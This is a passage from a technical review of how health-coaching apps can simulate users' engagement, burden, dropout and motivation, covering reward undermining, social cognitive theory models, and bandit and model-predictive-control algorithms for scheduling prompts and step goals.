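The variable u is 1 if the app recommends an activity and 0 if it does not, d is 1 if the patient carries out the recommendation, and w is random noise. The number a, between 0 and 1, determines how much of today's state persists until tomorrow. A negative b represents the burden of being asked. The value of c can be positive, if success builds confidence or habit, or negative, if the activity is tiring. When the app makes a recommendation, the patient follows it with probability

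σ(x + μ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x + μ))),

a logistic function that rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. The shift μ is higher for easier activities. Each activity has its own b, c and μ, but all of them act on the same x. The ROGUE model, by contrast, gives each message a separate state and makes no distinction between sending a message and the user acting on it.

That distinction creates a feedback loop. With a = 0.5, b = −0.6, c = 0.4 and μ = 0, a recommendation that the patient follows lowers x by 0.2, while one the patient ignores lowers it by 0.6. A patient who starts to ignore recommendations therefore becomes more likely to ignore the next one.

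Suppose this patient starts at x = 0 and receives a recommendation every day. Without noise, and with the average adherence in place of each day's random outcome, x falls to −0.40 on the second day, −0.64 on the third and −0.78 on the fourth. It settles where the daily loss and the daily recovery balance:

x = 0.5x − 0.6 + 0.4σ(x), which gives x ≈ −0.98.

By then, adherence has fallen from 50 per cent to about 27 per cent. Whether it would help for the app to ask less often depends on a. The table compares daily recommendations with recommendations every other day, for this patient and for an otherwise identical patient with a = 0.8.

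| Persistence a | Schedule | Adherence when asked | Activities completed in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Every day | 27% | 27 |
| 0.5 | Every other day | 43% | 21 |
| 0.8 | Every day | 5% | 5 |
| 0.8 | Every other day | 25% | 12 |

With a = 0.5, a day of rest improves adherence, but not by enough to make up for the missed recommendation. A myopic rule, such as a contextual bandit, recommends an activity every day and does better than alternating between recommendations and rest. With a = 0.8, burden accumulates for longer, and simulated users complete fewer than half as many activities under the myopic rule as under alternation.

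Patients in this model never drop out. To represent the risk of dropout, Pulick and colleagues subtract a daily penalty of β·σ(β₀ − x), which grows as x falls. The designer chooses β and β₀, and these values can determine which schedule is best. For the patient with a = 0.5, if a completed activity is worth 1 and β₀ is −2, asking every other day becomes better than asking every day once β exceeds about 0.6.

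### From 16 office workers to 100 synthetic patients

Pulick and colleagues obtained plausible parameter values from a micro-randomized trial that followed 16 participants for up to four working weeks. It had the same three options as the workplace trial that Li and colleagues used, but assigned them every hour instead of every half hour. Pulick and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model, which treats each worker's parameters as draws from a common distribution, so the estimates for workers with little data also use information from the others. The results suggest that both prompts were a burden, the prompt to move more than the prompt to stand, and that following a prompt raised engagement. Estimated persistence was low to moderate. The estimates were considerably uncertain because the trial had so few participants.

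They drew 100 synthetic patients from the fitted distribution and simulated 730 days for each, with at most one recommendation a day. They also gave the algorithms an invented "motivating" action, which has no reward or burden but can raise x if the patient carries it out.

Their algorithm, UCB-BOLD, plans with the engagement model while it learns each patient's parameters:

1. It estimates a, b and c by regressing the next day's state on the current state, the recommendation and the response, and it estimates μ from how often the patient follows each recommendation.
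2. Like ROGUE-UCB, it favours actions whose effects are still uncertain, here by adding a bonus to their reward.
3. It computes the best long-run policy for the estimated patient and applies it until enough new data have arrived to justify new estimates.

Pulick and colleagues prove that the regret of this method grows roughly with the square root of the number of days. In their simulations, a regret of 0 corresponds to the optimal policy and about 1 to choosing at random. Among the half of patients whom each algorithm served worst, average regret was 0.13 for UCB-BOLD and 0.37 for the next-best method, a form of Q-learning that plans ahead without a model of the patient. Among the worst-served 5 per cent, UCB-BOLD averaged 0.30 and Q-learning 0.66. A myopic bandit averaged 0.40 for its worst-served half and 0.87 for its worst-served 5 per cent.

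In some settings, one action was almost always best for up to about half of the patients, so a myopic or fixed rule served them as well as planning did. The patients who benefited had a more persistent engagement state or reacted more strongly to recommendations and to their own adherence, as in the a = 0.8 example. The advantage of planning also grew with the discount factor, the penalty for low engagement and the strength of the motivating action.

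The last of these calls for caution, because the motivating action comes from the designers, not the trial. Pulick and colleagues stress that they did not use the trial data to test their model's structure against alternatives. The synthetic patients follow the equations that UCB-BOLD assumes, which gives it the same kind of advantage that ROGUE-UCB had. The researchers also had to infer the latent engagement state from behaviour in the trial data, whereas the algorithms in the experiments observed it exactly every day.

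The change of time scale may matter even more. The researchers estimated persistence from one hour to the next but applied it to steps of one day, and they acknowledge that daily dynamics could be more or less persistent. Since persistence largely determines whether rest days are worthwhile, the experiments show which type of patient would benefit from planning, but not how common such patients are.

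### Why dropout is hard to estimate

One obstacle to estimating how prompts affect dropout is the small number of events. The 44 people in the first HeartSteps trial supplied thousands of step counts, but each of them could leave only once. It can be hard to detect an effect on dropout even in a large trial. *Effects of the Digital App "Support, Monitoring and Reminder Technology"* (2026) reports an 18-month trial of an app for people with mild cognitive impairment, in which 41.7 per cent of the 539 participants in the app group and 37.5 per cent of the 544 in the control group dropped out, a difference that was not statistically significant. It is even harder to estimate how much a single extra prompt adds to the hazard of dropout.

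The second obstacle is that people who leave stop producing data, which a larger sample would not fix. The remaining participants would still be representative if people left for reasons unrelated to their engagement, but a person with low engagement is less likely to answer the question that would reveal it. Statisticians call such missing data *informative*, because the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself.

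This distorts estimates of burden. Suppose half of the users have an engagement state of 1 and the other half −1, and a user in state x answers a daily check-in with probability σ(x). The true average state is 0, but 73 per cent of the first half answer and only 27 per cent of the second, so the average among those who answer is 0.46. Now suppose extra prompts lower everyone's state by 1. The average among those who answer falls by only 0.85, because the users in the worse state have become even less likely to reply. An estimate of the harm based on the answers is therefore 15 per cent too low, even though nobody has left for good.

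Randomizing the prompts does not solve this, because the prompts affect who answers later. The problem also undermines the proofs for UCB-BOLD, which assume that the app observes the engagement state every day. Pulick and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing to daily check-ins, but the patients closest to leaving are the most likely to skip them.

Field data suggest that missingness is often informative. Hamitouche, Barkat and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Indicators of Adherence and Retention in Adults*, analysed two remote trials of apps for depression. Of 2,201 participants, 1,108 never completed a questionnaire after the first assessment. Their average depression score at the start was only slightly higher than that of the others (14.4 compared with 13.9). Among those who continued, people whose depression improved had a 22 per cent lower hazard of stopping. Part of that link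 may be an artefact, because people who stay longer have more opportunities to record an improvement. If the rest is real, correcting for differences at the start is not enough, because changes in depression predict leaving and people who have left no longer report them.

*Effectiveness and Lessons Learned From an Occupational E-Mental Health Intervention* (2026) found that employees who dropped out of a workplace programme had started with more depression, anxiety and stress than those who stayed. A team that excludes people with incomplete records before fitting a simulator loses much of its evidence about the users whom coaching burdens most.

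Passive sensors can fill some of the gaps. *Long-term participant retention and engagement patterns* (2023) describes a study of 614 people who wore wristbands and answered phone surveys. Of those who stopped completing surveys after eight weeks, 44.6 per cent kept sharing wristband data, for an average of 42 weeks. Researchers can tell from step counts whether such people remain active, but not how they feel about the app. These participants also show that dropout is often gradual, so its date depends on which data stream researchers use.

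Another approach is to treat silence as a measurement. Researchers add an equation for the probability of an answer at each level of engagement and estimate it together with the equations for engagement itself, so a week without answers counts as evidence that engagement is low. However, the data cannot confirm the equation for answering, because users who are fed up, on holiday or happily moving on all leave the same blank record. Designers can instead simulate several versions, in which the people who left had engagement slightly or far below that of similar people who stayed, and check whether the same coaching policy performs best in each.

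## Intrinsic motivation and the effect of rewards on it

Many coaching programmes reward people for being active, with money, points or badges. Rewards usually increase the activity while they last, but their effect afterwards is less certain. Someone who used to walk for pleasure may come to see walking as a way to earn points, and once the points stop, she may walk less than she did before the programme. In a simulator that omits this overjustification effect, rewards do no lasting harm, so a policy can use them freely without being penalised.

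### The experiments with puzzles and drawings

In 1971, Edward Deci predicted that people rewarded for an activity they already enjoyed would do it less after the rewards stopped than they had before the rewards began. Most psychologists at the time expected a rewarded behaviour to return to its earlier level. Deci's paper *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* reports three experiments, with 24, 24 and 8 students.

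*Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes Deci's first experiment. Students came to three sessions on different days and assembled puzzle pieces into three-dimensional figures. During each session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on a pretext. The students could continue with the puzzles, read magazines or do anything else they liked, while a hidden observer timed how long they spent on the puzzles. Deci used this free-choice time to measure intrinsic motivation, because the students had no reward to gain and believed that nobody was watching. In the second session, one group was paid a dollar for each puzzle they solved. In the third, the experimenter told this group that the money had run out. The other group never heard about payment.

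*Monetary Reward Damages Intrinsic Drive*, a summary by the consulting firm Zviran, reports that the paid group spent roughly 3.5 to 4 minutes on the puzzles in the first free period, 5 minutes on the day with payment, and 2.5 to 3 minutes afterwards. According to Zviran, the unpaid group's time held steady or rose a little, whereas Ryan and colleagues report that it fell, but by less than the paid group's. They also note that the difference between the groups was only marginally significant and that the experiment was far too small by modern standards.

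In the second experiment, two teams of four wrote headlines at a student newspaper. One team received 50 cents per headline for three weeks. After the payments ended, the unpaid team kept getting faster, while the paid team hardly improved. In the third experiment, Deci repeated the puzzle sessions with praise instead of money. Free-choice time fell in the group without praise but stayed about the same in the group that received it.

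Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) tested how rewards affect intrinsic motivation in 51 nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some agreed to draw to win a "Good Player" certificate, some received the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and some received nothing. One to two weeks later, the researchers put the pens out during free play. The children who had drawn for the certificate spent about 9 per cent of their time with the pens, compared with 17 per cent for those who had received nothing and 18 per cent for those who had received the certificate as a surprise. Because both rewarded groups received the same certificate, the difference came from expecting it while drawing. The researchers argued that the children who expected the certificate concluded from their own behaviour that they had been drawing for the prize.

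### The dispute over the meta-analyses

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies of this kind. Cameron and Pierce had concluded from a smaller meta-analysis in 1994 that undermining was a minor problem, and Eisenberger and Cameron extended that analysis in 1996. The table compares the results as d, the difference between the rewarded and unrewarded groups in standard deviations. A negative value means the reward reduced intrinsic motivation. Values in brackets are not statistically significant. The second column gives a rough equivalent in a walking app.

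| Reward | In a walking app | Free choice, Deci and colleagues | Stated interest, Deci and colleagues | Free choice, Cameron, Eisenberger and Pierce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | "You walked further than last week" | 0.33 | 0.31 | Positive |
| Unexpected reward | A surprise voucher after a walk | (0.01) | (0.05) | No effect |
| Reward unrelated to the task | A voucher for joining | (−0.14) | (0.21) | (0.10) |
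| Reward for taking part | Points for any walk | −0.40 | −0.15 | −0.29 |
| Reward for finishing | Points for completing a set route | −0.36 | −0.17 | (−0.12) |
| Reward for doing well | A prize for beating a target | −0.28 | (−0.01) | (−0.13) |

Both sides found that praise helps, that unexpected rewards do no harm, and that people who expect a reward for taking part later choose the activity less often. They disagree about rewards for finishing or doing well. Cameron, Eisenberger and Pierce found only small effects that could be due to chance, but they had eight free-choice studies of each kind of reward, while Deci and colleagues had 20 for finishing and 32 for doing well. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, called the 1994 analysis seriously flawed. They were judging their opponents' work, but they published a study-by-study list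 of the differences.

The smaller meta-analyses included tasks that experimenters had chosen because they were dull. Deci and colleagues left such tasks out of their main analysis, since a reward can hardly undermine an interest that does not exist. That is sensible for testing the theory, but in coaching it means their averages apply to users who already enjoy walking.

The largest effect in the review, an average of −0.88, comes from a reward design that is common in apps. In six studies, people could earn more by performing better but received less than the maximum, and the researchers compared them with people who received neither a reward nor feedback. The rewarded group also got a sign that they had done poorly, so the reward alone may not explain the effect. A points scheme that gives 40 out of 100 for a short walk also combines a reward with a sign of poor performance.

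The averages also combine groups that responded differently. Tangible rewards reduced free choice more among children (−0.39) than among students (−0.27), and praise had a clear benefit only for students. Neither group closely resembles the middle-aged and older patients in many activity programmes.

### Whether the effect extends to health behaviour

Promberger and Marteau (2013), in *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, asked whether this literature predicts that payment will undermine healthy behaviour. They found strong evidence of undermining for simple tasks, but doubted that the effect extends to health. Few people begin a diet or an exercise programme because they enjoy it, so there may be little enjoyment for a reward to reduce.

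Two field experiments on weight loss support this doubt. Sen, Huffman and colleagues (2017), in *Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation for Weight Loss?*, surveyed participants before and after payments began and found no evidence that intrinsic motivation had fallen. However, a survey is a weak test, because in the laboratory studies that Deci and colleagues reviewed, tangible rewards had an effect of −0.34 on what people chose to do but only −0.07 on how interested they said they were. A similar effect on dieters could easily go unnoticed in a questionnaire.

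*Financial motivation undermines potential enjoyment in an intensive diet and activity intervention* reports contrary evidence from a trial that paid people for three weeks to eat better and move more. Participants for whom money was not an important motive came to enjoy the new behaviours more, while those who cared more about the money had smaller gains in enjoyment. This suggests that payment can stop enjoyment from growing, which matters for people who start with little of it. But the researchers did not control how much participants cared about the money, and those who cared more may have differed in other ways.

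### What self-determination theory requires of a simulator

Deci's experiments led to self-determination theory, which explains why a dollar and a compliment have different effects. According to Ryan and colleagues, people have three basic psychological needs: *autonomy*, the feeling that their actions are their own; *competence*, the feeling of being effective; and *relatedness*, the feeling of caring for others and mattering to them. The part of the theory about rewards focuses on the first two. A reward that people experience as pressure reduces their sense of autonomy and therefore their intrinsic motivation. A reward that shows them they are doing well adds to their sense of competence and can increase their intrinsic motivation.

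The same reward can have opposing effects on intrinsic motivation, and its wording may decide which is stronger. Deci and colleagues cite an experiment in which one group heard "Excellent, you should keep up the good work" and another learned only that they had scored well above average. The praise containing "should" left people with less intrinsic motivation. *Relation of reward contingency and interpersonal context*, a 1983 experiment by Ryan, Mims and Koestner with 96 students, found a similar contrast for payment. Rewards for good performance reduced intrinsic motivation more when the experimenter gave them in a controlling way.

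According to the theory, people who do not enjoy an activity can still become motivated to do it through *internalization*, in which they take on an outside goal as their own. Ryan and Deci distinguish a person who acts because of outside pressure from one who pursues a goal she has accepted. A cardiac patient may never like the treadmill but still use it willingly because she wants to stay well. She has little intrinsic motivation, but she may keep exercising after a programme ends.

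A simulator that follows this theory needs several features that the models of habituation and burden lack:

- The action must specify what the user has to do for a reward and whether she knows about it in advance. A single action called "reward" would combine surprise vouchers, which seem harmless, with points for each walk, which may not be.
- Each action needs two effects on motivation, a loss through pressure and a gain through a sense of competence. For points they may nearly cancel out, while informative praise has mostly the second.
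- The immediate pull of a reward must be separate from its effect on motivation, because a reward can increase walking today and reduce the wish to walk tomorrow.
- Enjoyment and internalized goals should be separate variables if the simulated population includes people who exercise willingly without liking it.

The theory gives much less detail about how motivation recovers. In most of these experiments, researchers measured motivation once, soon after a short period of rewards. The results provide no reliable figure for how much motivation returns in a week or a month, so a designer has to assume a rate, as with recovery from habituation.

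### Bénabou and Tirole: a reward as bad news

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (2003), explain undermining without assuming that people dislike pressure. In their model, the person who offers a reward knows something that the recipient does not, such as how unpleasant the task is. Let c be the cost of the effort to the recipient, V the benefit she gets from success, θ the probability that her effort succeeds and b a bonus for success. She does not know c, but she has a private clue σ about it, such as her experience of a similar task. She makes the effort if

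θ(V + b) ≥ E[c | σ, b].

The right-hand side is the cost she expects, given her clue and the size of the bonus. The bonus appears on both sides because it increases what she can gain and is also evidence about the task. If coaches tend to pay more for unpleasant tasks, a generous bonus suggests that the task is unpleasant.

Suppose effort always succeeds (θ = 1), a walk benefits the user by 5, and its cost is either 2 or 6, which she considers equally likely. She expects a cost of 4, so she walks. Now the coach offers a bonus of 2. She believes that coaches do this only for unpleasant walks, so she concludes that the cost is 6. While the bonus lasts, her total benefit is 7 and she still walks. Once it ends, the cost of 6 exceeds the benefit of 5, and she stays at home. The coach cannot avoid this by never rewarding unpleasant walks, because in the full model a user who faces one usually has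 a discouraging clue of her own and would not go without the bonus.

The same reasoning applies to distrust. If the coach knows more about the user's ability than she does, she can take a large bonus as a sign that the coach doubts she would succeed or make the effort without it.

In this model, a reward increases effort while it lasts, though by less than its size alone would suggest, and reduces motivation afterwards. The harm should shrink as the user gains experience, because someone who has taken fifty walks already knows what walking is like and infers little about it from a bonus. The harm also depends on whether users believe the app knows something about them that they don't, which is far from certain.

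The model implies a problem for simulators fitted to trial data. If participants know that an app gives bonuses at random, a bonus contains no information about the task, and this kind of harm disappears. A trained policy might then learn to offer bonuses mainly to reluctant users, who could notice the pattern and conclude something discouraging about the task. The effect of a bonus therefore depends on what users believe about the policy, and a transition rule P(s′|s, a) estimated from the randomized trial would miss the harm unless the state s included those beliefs.

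Self-determination theory makes a different prediction for random bonuses. People may feel controlled if they must walk to qualify for one, even though recipients are chosen by lottery. Telling users in a trial how the bonuses work could therefore help separate the two explanations.

### Value learning and disappointed expectations

The simplest learning model does not produce undermining at all. Suppose a user keeps a running estimate Q of how rewarding a walk is and corrects it after each walk:

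Q′ = Q + α(i + r − Q),

where i is her enjoyment of the walk, r the outside reward and α the speed of learning. With i = 10, r = 5 and α = 0.2, her estimate rises from 10 towards 15 as long as the rewards continue. After the first unpaid walks it falls to 14, 13.2 and 12.6, and it approaches 10 without ever going below it. This is the return to the earlier level that most psychologists expected in 1971. A simulator that adds rewards to enjoyment in this way rules out undermining before it sees any data.

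To get a fall below the starting level, the model needs another ingredient. One possibility is that people judge a walk against the reward they have come to expect, m:

m′ = m + α(r − m), and the walk feels worth i + r − λm.

With λ = 0.5, the first paid walk feels worth 15. After 20 paid walks, the user takes the reward almost for granted, and a paid walk feels worth about 12.5. The first unpaid walk then feels worth only 7.5, less than a walk did before the rewards began. After five unpaid walks, the value is back up to 9.2, so this version predicts that the dip fades if the user keeps walking. However, m changes only when the user walks, so if she is disappointed enough to stop, her expectations stay the same and the dip can last.

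Machine-learning researchers often use "intrinsic motivation" to mean a bonus added to an algorithm's reward when it reaches an unfamiliar state or makes a surprising observation, so that it explores more. This curiosity bonus affects how the coaching algorithm learns and is unrelated to whether the user enjoys walking.

### A stock of motivation

A more direct way to put self-determination theory into a simulator is to treat motivation as a stock M between 0 and 1, which controlling rewards deplete and successes refill. A simple version is

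M′ = M + ρ·s·(1 − M) − φ·M − κ·r·M.

Here, s is 1 if the user completes a walk that day, and r is 1 if the app offers a controlling reward. The three rates determine how much a success adds (ρ), how much fades every day (φ) and how much a reward removes (κ). A designer can add a gain for informative praise, of the same form as the one for success. Suppose the user's chance of walking is M on an ordinary day and M + 0.3 on a day with a reward.

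The values ρ = 0.04, φ = 0.02 and κ = 0.04 illustrate how the equation behaves and do not come from data. A user who starts at M = 0.5 and never receives a reward stays there, because her successes restore exactly as much motivation as fades. The table compares her with an identical user who receives rewards for 30 days. It uses the average chance of walking instead of a random outcome for each day.

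| | No rewards | Rewards on days 1 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of walking on day 1 | 50% | 80% |
| On day 30 | 50% | 62% |
| On day 31 | 50% | 31% |
| On day 60 | 50% | 38% |
| Walks on days 1 to 30 | 15 | 20.5 |
| Walks on days 31 to 60 | 15 | 10.4 |

By day 30, the rewards have produced 5.5 additional walks. By day 60, the gain has shrunk to about one walk. If the user receives no more rewards, her motivation slowly returns to 0.5, but by then she has missed about 12 walks since the payments ended. Overall, the rewards have reduced her total by about six walks, although a study that ended by day 60 would still show a gain.

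The result is different for a user who starts at M = 0.1. She has little motivation to lose, and the rewards get her to complete walks she would otherwise have skipped. After 30 days of rewards, her motivation is 0.24, compared with 0.16 without them. The equation is therefore consistent both with undermining in people who like an activity and with the doubt that undermining occurs in people who do not. Data are needed to determine which group is more common among the users of a coaching app.

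None of the simulators in the previous sections has such a stock. ADAPT's simulator comes closest, with a weekly score for feelings about being active, but ADAPT's policy offers no rewards. With little change, Pulick and colleagues' engagement model could represent part of the effect. A reward would have a high μ, which makes the user more likely to comply today, and a strongly negative b, which lowers her state tomorrow.

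### Gotzian's model of HeartSteps

The first HeartSteps trial poses a related puzzle. The response to walking suggestions faded, but participants' total daily steps did not decline. Gotzian (2020), in *Modeling the decreasing intervention effect in digital health*, a master's thesis, proposes that people got used to the notifications while also making walking a practice of their own. Her model moves in half-hour steps, and its core consists of two equations, given here with her default values and without random noise:

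N′ = 0.4·S + 0.98·N

A′ = 0.9·A + 0.5·S·(1 − N) + 0.1·W + 0.1·(0.11·L − A)

S is 1 if the app sends a notification, and N is the person's habituation to notifications. A is the person's attitude to walking, between 0 and 1. It rises after a notification, but by less when N is high. A also rises after a recent walk (W = 1) and with L, the usual number of walks per day over the past week. A better attitude makes a walk in the next half hour more likely. Barriers such as a meeting or illness make it less likely, as do walks already taken that day.

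The second influence on A is what Gotzian calls internalization, in which walking improves the attitude and so leads to more walking, whether or not the app sends anything. In her simulations, the average attitude was 0.64 with this feedback and 0.06 without it. With two to five notifications a day, the response to each one weakened while the overall attitude stayed level, much as in the trial. With one a day, the attitude rose by about 20 per cent over the study.

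This difference comes from recovery. One notification reduces the effect of an immediate second one to 60 per cent. The effect recovers to 85 per cent after about a day and 90 per cent after 35 hours. With one notification a day, it settles at about 75 per cent, and with two evenly spaced notifications a day, at about 35 per cent. With three, the equation makes the effect slightly negative, so each notification worsens the attitude. Anyone who reuses the model should therefore cap N, unless they want to represent irritation and have evidence for it.

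Gotzian could not confirm these recovery times with the HeartSteps data. Gotzian shows estimates for two arbitrarily chosen participants. Nine of the twelve parameters converged, meaning that separate runs of the estimation agreed on them, but neither habituation parameter did. Participants had received only 106 notifications on average, and many measurements of their circumstances were missing. The fitted model rarely predicted walking better than always guessing that a person would not walk, which was correct in about 82 per cent of half-hours. Gotzian suggests grouping similar people and estimates that this would take about 200 participants.

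The thesis uses "internalization" more narrowly than self-determination theory does. In the model, walking reinforces further walking, but the user never adopts a goal as her own. The model also has no rewards and no loss of autonomy, so it cannot produce undermining. Its contribution is to separate a fast response to the app from a slow change in the person, a separation that a model of undermining also needs.

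### Telling undermining from fatigue

While rewards continue, undermining can produce the same behaviour as a reward losing its novelty. In the 60-day example, the chance of walking falls from 80 to 62 per cent over the first 30 days. A habituation model could reproduce the same decline by leaving motivation at 0.5 and shrinking the effect of the reward from 30 percentage points to 12. The models differ on day 31, after the rewards end, when the undermining model predicts a 31 per cent chance of walking and the habituation model predicts 50 per cent. Sen, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) describe this test in *The Effects of Financial Incentives on Intrinsic Motivation for Health Behaviors*, writing that if payment crowds out motivation, behaviour should fall below its earlier level once the payment ends.

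| Explanation | While rewards continue | After they end |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation to the reward | The gain shrinks | Back to the earlier level |
| Physical fatigue | Activity falls as tiredness builds up | Possibly below the earlier level, until the person has rested |
| Simple value learning | The gain grows to a steady level | Back to the earlier level from above |
| Disappointed expectations | A large gain at first, then a smaller one | Below the earlier level, until unpaid walks change the expectation |
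| Bénabou and Tirole | A smaller gain than the bonus alone would produce | Below the earlier level, until experience corrects the belief |
| Depleted stock of motivation | The gain shrinks | Below the earlier level, with recovery through success |
| Gotzian's model, for notifications | The response to each one weakens | The level that the person's own walking sustains |

A fall below the earlier level is therefore not enough to show undermining. Fatigue can also cause a fall, although a few days of rest should reverse it. Motivation may also decline without any reward, as it did among the students in Deci's third experiment who received no praise. A test for undermining has to compare people who had the reward with people who never did, for long enough to show how quickly the gap between them closes.

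The usual micro-randomized trial is poorly suited to this test, as it is to measuring recovery from habituation, because it has almost no long breaks. Participants also keep expecting the next reward. Researchers could instead randomize the week in which each person's rewards stop for good, then keep measuring activity for a month or two. They would need to measure behaviour as well as stated interest, since Deci and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.35 between the two. They would also need data from people who leave when the payments end, because those who had come to walk only for the money may leave first.

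## Self-efficacy and habit in control-engineering models

In Gotzian's model, walking makes further walking more likely. Social Cognitive Theory, which the psychologist Albert Bandura set out in 1986 and which is one of the most influential accounts of health behaviour, offers one explanation. It holds that success gives people self-efficacy, or confidence in their ability, so they try again. A co-developer of the theory's mathematical version notes in BioMed Central's *How can we measure health behavior theories mathematically?* that the theory exists almost entirely in narrative form, but a simulator needs numbers for how much confidence a success adds and how long that confidence lasts. In *Development of a dynamic computational model of social cognitive theory*, Riley, Martin and colleagues (2015) turned the theory into equations using methods from control engineering, which is also used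 to design autopilots and pacemakers.

### Motivation as a system of tanks

The equations treat each psychological quantity as the level of fluid in a tank. Causes flow in, the level drains over time, and part of what drains feeds other tanks. The simplified version that Cevallos, Martín and colleagues (2022) use in *Un esquema de decisiones para intervenciones adaptativas comportamentales de actividad física* has five tanks: self-efficacy, outcome expectancy (what the person expects to gain from walking), cues to action, the outcomes of walking, and behaviour itself, in steps per day. With simpler letters than theirs, the equation for self-efficacy is

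τ · dE/dt = γ·G(t − θ₁) + β·B(t − θ₂) − E(t) + ζ(t).

- E is the level of self-efficacy, and dE/dt is the speed at which it changes.
- τ is the time constant. With no inflow, the level falls to 37 per cent of its starting value after τ days.
- G is goal attainment, the steps walked minus the goal. It is negative when the person falls short, and γ sets how strongly it affects confidence.
- B is behaviour, and β sets how much confidence comes from walking itself, whatever the goal was.
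- θ₁ and θ₂ are delays, for effects that take a few days to appear.
- −E(t) is the drain, which is faster when the tank is fuller.
- ζ stands for everything else, such as an illness.

Behaviour follows an equation of the same form, and self-efficacy is one of its inflows, so the two tanks feed each other. With one-day steps, the time constant plays the same role as persistence in Pulick and colleagues' engagement model. A time constant of four days corresponds to a persistence of about 0.78.

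A feedback loop can change much more slowly than the processes within it. Freigoun (2021), in *Dynamic Modeling, System Identification, and Control Engineering Approaches*, reduces the model to three tanks and picks values for a numerical demonstration, including a time constant of 0.2 for behaviour and 4 for self-efficacy. Suppose the time unit is one day and the app permanently raises the daily goal by 1,000 steps without changing the points on offer. In this version the goal also affects behaviour directly, and within two days the user walks about 720 more steps a day. She is still about 280 short of the increase in the goal, and this shortfall lowers her self-efficacy. After 30 days the gain has fallen to about 300 steps, and after 60 days to little more than 100. It eventually disappears, because with these values the direct effect of the goal and the effect of lower self-efficacy happen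 to cancel. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a one-week study could record an increase that would not last.

### The best level of challenge

Designers of walking programmes look for goals that are "ambitious but doable". *Tutorial for Using Control Systems Engineering to Optimize Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions* (Hekler, Rivera and colleagues, 2018) states this as a hypothesis about self-efficacy. For the person in the paper's example, a goal below 4,500 steps is too easy to affect her confidence, even when she meets it. A somewhat higher goal builds confidence over time. At 9,000 steps or more, she misses the goal so often that her confidence falls. The best range shifts with stress, the weather and the points on offer.

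A small calculation shows where such a range comes from. Suppose a user always meets a goal of 5,000 steps, never meets one of 10,000, and has a chance of success that falls in a straight line between them. Let x be the goal's position on that line, from 0 to 1. A success adds x to her confidence, because a harder goal is better evidence of ability, and a miss subtracts 0.4. The average change per day is

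(1 − x)·x − x·0.4 = x·(0.6 − x).

| Daily goal | Chance of meeting it | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 steps | 100% | 0 |
| 6,500 steps | 70% | +0.09 |
| 8,000 steps | 40% | 0 |
| 9,000 steps | 20% | −0.16 |

A goal of 6,500 steps a day is best for her confidence, and she misses it three days in ten. In a simulator where higher goals always bring more steps, a policy will instead learn to set the highest goal allowed.

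The tank equations alone cannot make a mid-level goal work best, because they are linear. Doubling an increase in the goal doubles all its effects, and the long-run effect of raising the goal on walking has the same sign at every level. Cevallos and colleagues' version gets the necessary nonlinearity from the rule that the app grants points only if the user meets the goal, so a goal out of reach also cuts off the rewards. Martín, Rivera and colleagues (2018), in *Development of a Control-Oriented Model of Social Cognitive Theory*, used their model to work out which goals are ambitious but doable in such a programme. A designer who wants a mid-level goal to work best without points must build the nonlinearity into the equation for self-efficacy.

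### Just Walk: a model for each person

Engineers estimate a model like this by *system identification*, which means varying the inputs on a designed schedule and recording how the system responds. Just Walk did this with inactive adults aged 40 to 65 whose body mass index was between 25 and 45. After two weeks without goals, an app gave them a new step goal every morning for 12 weeks, usually between one and two times their normal daily steps. It also announced a reward of 100 to 500 points for meeting the goal, with 500 points worth one dollar. The schedule was fixed in advance and did not adapt to how the participant was doing.

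Each schedule was a sum of waves. The waves for goals and points had different frequencies so that the analysis could separate their effects. The pattern repeated every 16 days, at least five times. A 14-day pattern would have put each goal on the same weekday in every cycle. The repetition let the researchers fit a model to some cycles and check it on others.

The first models they fitted have no psychological structure. An ARX model (autoregressive with exogenous inputs) predicts today's steps as a weighted sum of the steps, goals and points of the last one to three days. For some people, the sum also includes how busy or stressed they expected to be. The average fit across 20 participants was 19.2 per cent, ranging from 6.3 to 46. On their index, this average means that the typical error is 19.2 per cent smaller than if one always guessed the person's average step count.

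Hekler and colleagues judge these fits by conventions for the share of variance explained, and 16 of the 20 people reached their threshold of 13 per cent. That comparison is too strict, since an error reduction of 19.2 per cent corresponds to about 35 per cent of the variance. But it is also too lenient, because the average includes days used for fitting and the researchers chose each model after an exhaustive search. For a model with four inputs, Freigoun describes 20 ways of dividing the cycles and 243 combinations of time lags, which give 4,860 candidates. The researchers chose among these partly by their fit on the held-out cycles, so those cycles were no longer an independent test.

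The table gives the long-run change in daily steps implied by three of the candidates for the best-predicted participant, to show how uncertain this change remains given the data.

| Overall fit | Goal raised by 1,000 steps | 100 more points on offer | One point busier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41.3% | +510 | +208 | +142 |
| 42.3% | +690 | +628 | +566 |
| 46.0% | +590 | +169 | +1,074 |

The candidate models' estimates are roughly similar for goals, which is encouraging for an app that mainly sets goals. They differ almost fourfold for points and more than sevenfold for busyness. Even the estimates for goals are extrapolations, because the slowest cycle in the schedule lasted 16 days. This design would mostly miss a loss of confidence that takes a month to show, and Freigoun recommends slower variation in future experiments.

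### How the controller chooses tomorrow's goal

Once a person has a model, *model predictive control* can use it to set goals. Unlike the reinforcement-learning methods in the earlier sections, it does not learn a policy by trial and error. It plans again every morning:

1. It estimates the user's current state from her recent steps and corrects yesterday's prediction.
2. It uses the model to simulate the next days under different sequences of goals and points.
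3. It picks the sequence with the lowest cost. The cost grows with the distance between predicted steps and the target, and the designer can add penalties, for instance for abrupt changes in the goal.
4. It sends only today's goal and offer, waits for the result and starts again.

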